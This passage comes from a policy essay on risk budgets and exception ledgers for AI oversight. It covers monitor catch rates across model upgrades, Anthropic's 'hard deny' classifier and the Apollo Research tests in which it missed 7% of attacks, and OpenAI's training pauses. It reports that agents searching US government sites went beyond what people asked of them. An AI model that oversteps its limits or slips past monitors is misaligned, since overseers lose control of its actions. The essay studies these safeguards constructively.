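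Reactors change slowly, so a pump's failure rate this year is a good guide to next year's, but an AI developer may replace the whole system several times a year. Epoch AI's test was out of date by the time Owen and Bye described it, because newer models had appeared while the researchers were writing up the results. A measurement of how well a monitor catches one model's harmful actions may be a poor guide to how well it will catch the next model's.

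When OpenAI tried out its long-running model, the company's existing tests missed new kinds of failure, and staff had to write new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI writes in its guidelines on safety cases that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard for these arguments to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The charges need to be recalculated after each upgrade, but the results can be misleading. In the ledger example, 20% of harmful changes got past both human review and the monitor, and skipping review raised that to 40%. Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, so that reviewers catch only 20% of its harmful changes and the monitor only 30%.

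| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes that get past both checks | 20% | 56% |
| Harmful changes that get past the monitor alone | 40% | 70% |
| Increase from skipping human review | 20 points | 14 points |

After the upgrade, harmful changes get through nearly three times as often, yet the risk counted against the budget for skipping human review falls by almost a third. The ledger would show more room for exceptions even though the system had become much less safe, because the budget counts only the risk that exceptions add, and most of the increase here is in the baseline. A developer therefore needs a separate limit on the whole system's risk when no exceptions are in force, and has to check a new model against that limit before consulting the ledger.

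Exceptions should expire when a new model replaces the old one. Teams can reapply, and reviewers can use new measurements to decide how much of the risk budget each exception uses. But if the developer has promised to limit total risk for the year, the budget shouldn't reset with the new model. Otherwise, teams could make room for more exceptions by replacing the model sooner.

Reassessing risk at fixed intervals is a weaker safeguard than reassessing it when a system changes. OpenAI checks its risk reports every six months, and more than one new model could arrive between checks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

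A ledger can become invalid even if the model doesn't change, for example when every estimate depends on a sandbox being secure and someone finds a hole in it. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them, require a plan for pausing all affected training as soon as a new problem may invalidate a safety case. The equivalent for a ledger would be to suspend every exception whose charge depended on the mistaken claim, which is easy if each entry lists the claims it relies on.

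### Losses that nobody can reverse

A risk budget of 1% a year treats a 1% chance of an accident that year as acceptable. This is uncontroversial for an online service, because the company can apologise, repair the fault and do better the next year. There may be no such opportunity after a loss that nobody can recover from, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

An annual budget that refills also allows a lot of risk to build up over time. At 1% a year, the chance of such a loss is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. A developer could keep the total over all time to 1% by allowing 0.5% in the first year and halving the allowance each year after that. By the eighth year the allowance would be about 1 in 26,000, far below anything current methods can estimate.

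One response is to declare some risks intolerable and forbid them. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright rather than manage their use. The EU's AI Act similarly prohibits some uses of AI. A campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines advocates clear limits that all countries accept and can verify.

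Deciding what to prohibit is difficult because a ban on every act that might contribute to extinction would cover almost everything. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That definition is clear enough to use, but it doesn't separate losses that can be recovered, such as a billion dollars that a large company could repay, from those that can't.

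A prohibition works better on a specific action that software or an inspector can recognise. Anthropic's classifier has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. The agent can't get permission for these actions, however good its reasons, and a person who wants to take one must do so without the classifier's approval. This rule protects against persuasive requests more completely than a budget does, because the agent can't argue about how much risk an action counts for or wait for the budget to reset. But the rule still depends on the classifier detecting the action. In tests that the safety company Apollo Research designed to find its weak points, the classifier missed 7% of attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

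Each added prohibition also brings a risk, because the action stays forbidden even when it would prevent a worse accident. The people who wrote the rule may not have foreseen that case. It therefore makes sense to keep the list short. Jackson and colleagues cite a proposal to combine firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. A budget would then cover only losses that an organisation and its neighbours could survive.

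A full pause is even simpler, because it stops the activity instead of sorting acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. OpenAI has tried it twice. In August 2026, TechSpot reported, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and suspended research in which advanced models could run code or use the internet. Some of that research resumed under tighter controls.

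The second pause came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what people had asked of them. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and described its new safeguards the following month.

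A pause doesn't require estimating how much risk each exception adds, so it can work even when the ledger is worthless. But it reduces the total risk only if something improves before work resumes. If a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and starts two weeks late with the same safeguards, the chance is still 0.1%. OpenAI did add safeguards, and it no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training. But its condition for resuming was its own confidence, which no outsider could measure and commercial pressure could affect. A pause in training also does nothing about exceptions for models already in use.

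Competitors may not stop at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and saw no need to pause in August as long as its safeguards held. That was reasonable if the safeguards were holding, since a pause would have delayed useful work without improving safety. But this reasoning makes the decision depend on the company's assessment of its own safeguards, and the Hugging Face breach happened partly because OpenAI had underestimated its own model.

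An automatic pause avoids some of this. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run stops if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, so no one has to argue for stopping it. A developer could add a similar trigger to its ledger. If the total passed a second, higher limit, or if an audit found that the estimates were badly wrong, the affected work would stop until people outside the team agreed on what had to change. The condition for restarting should be written down before the pause begins, when nobody is yet worried about a delayed release.
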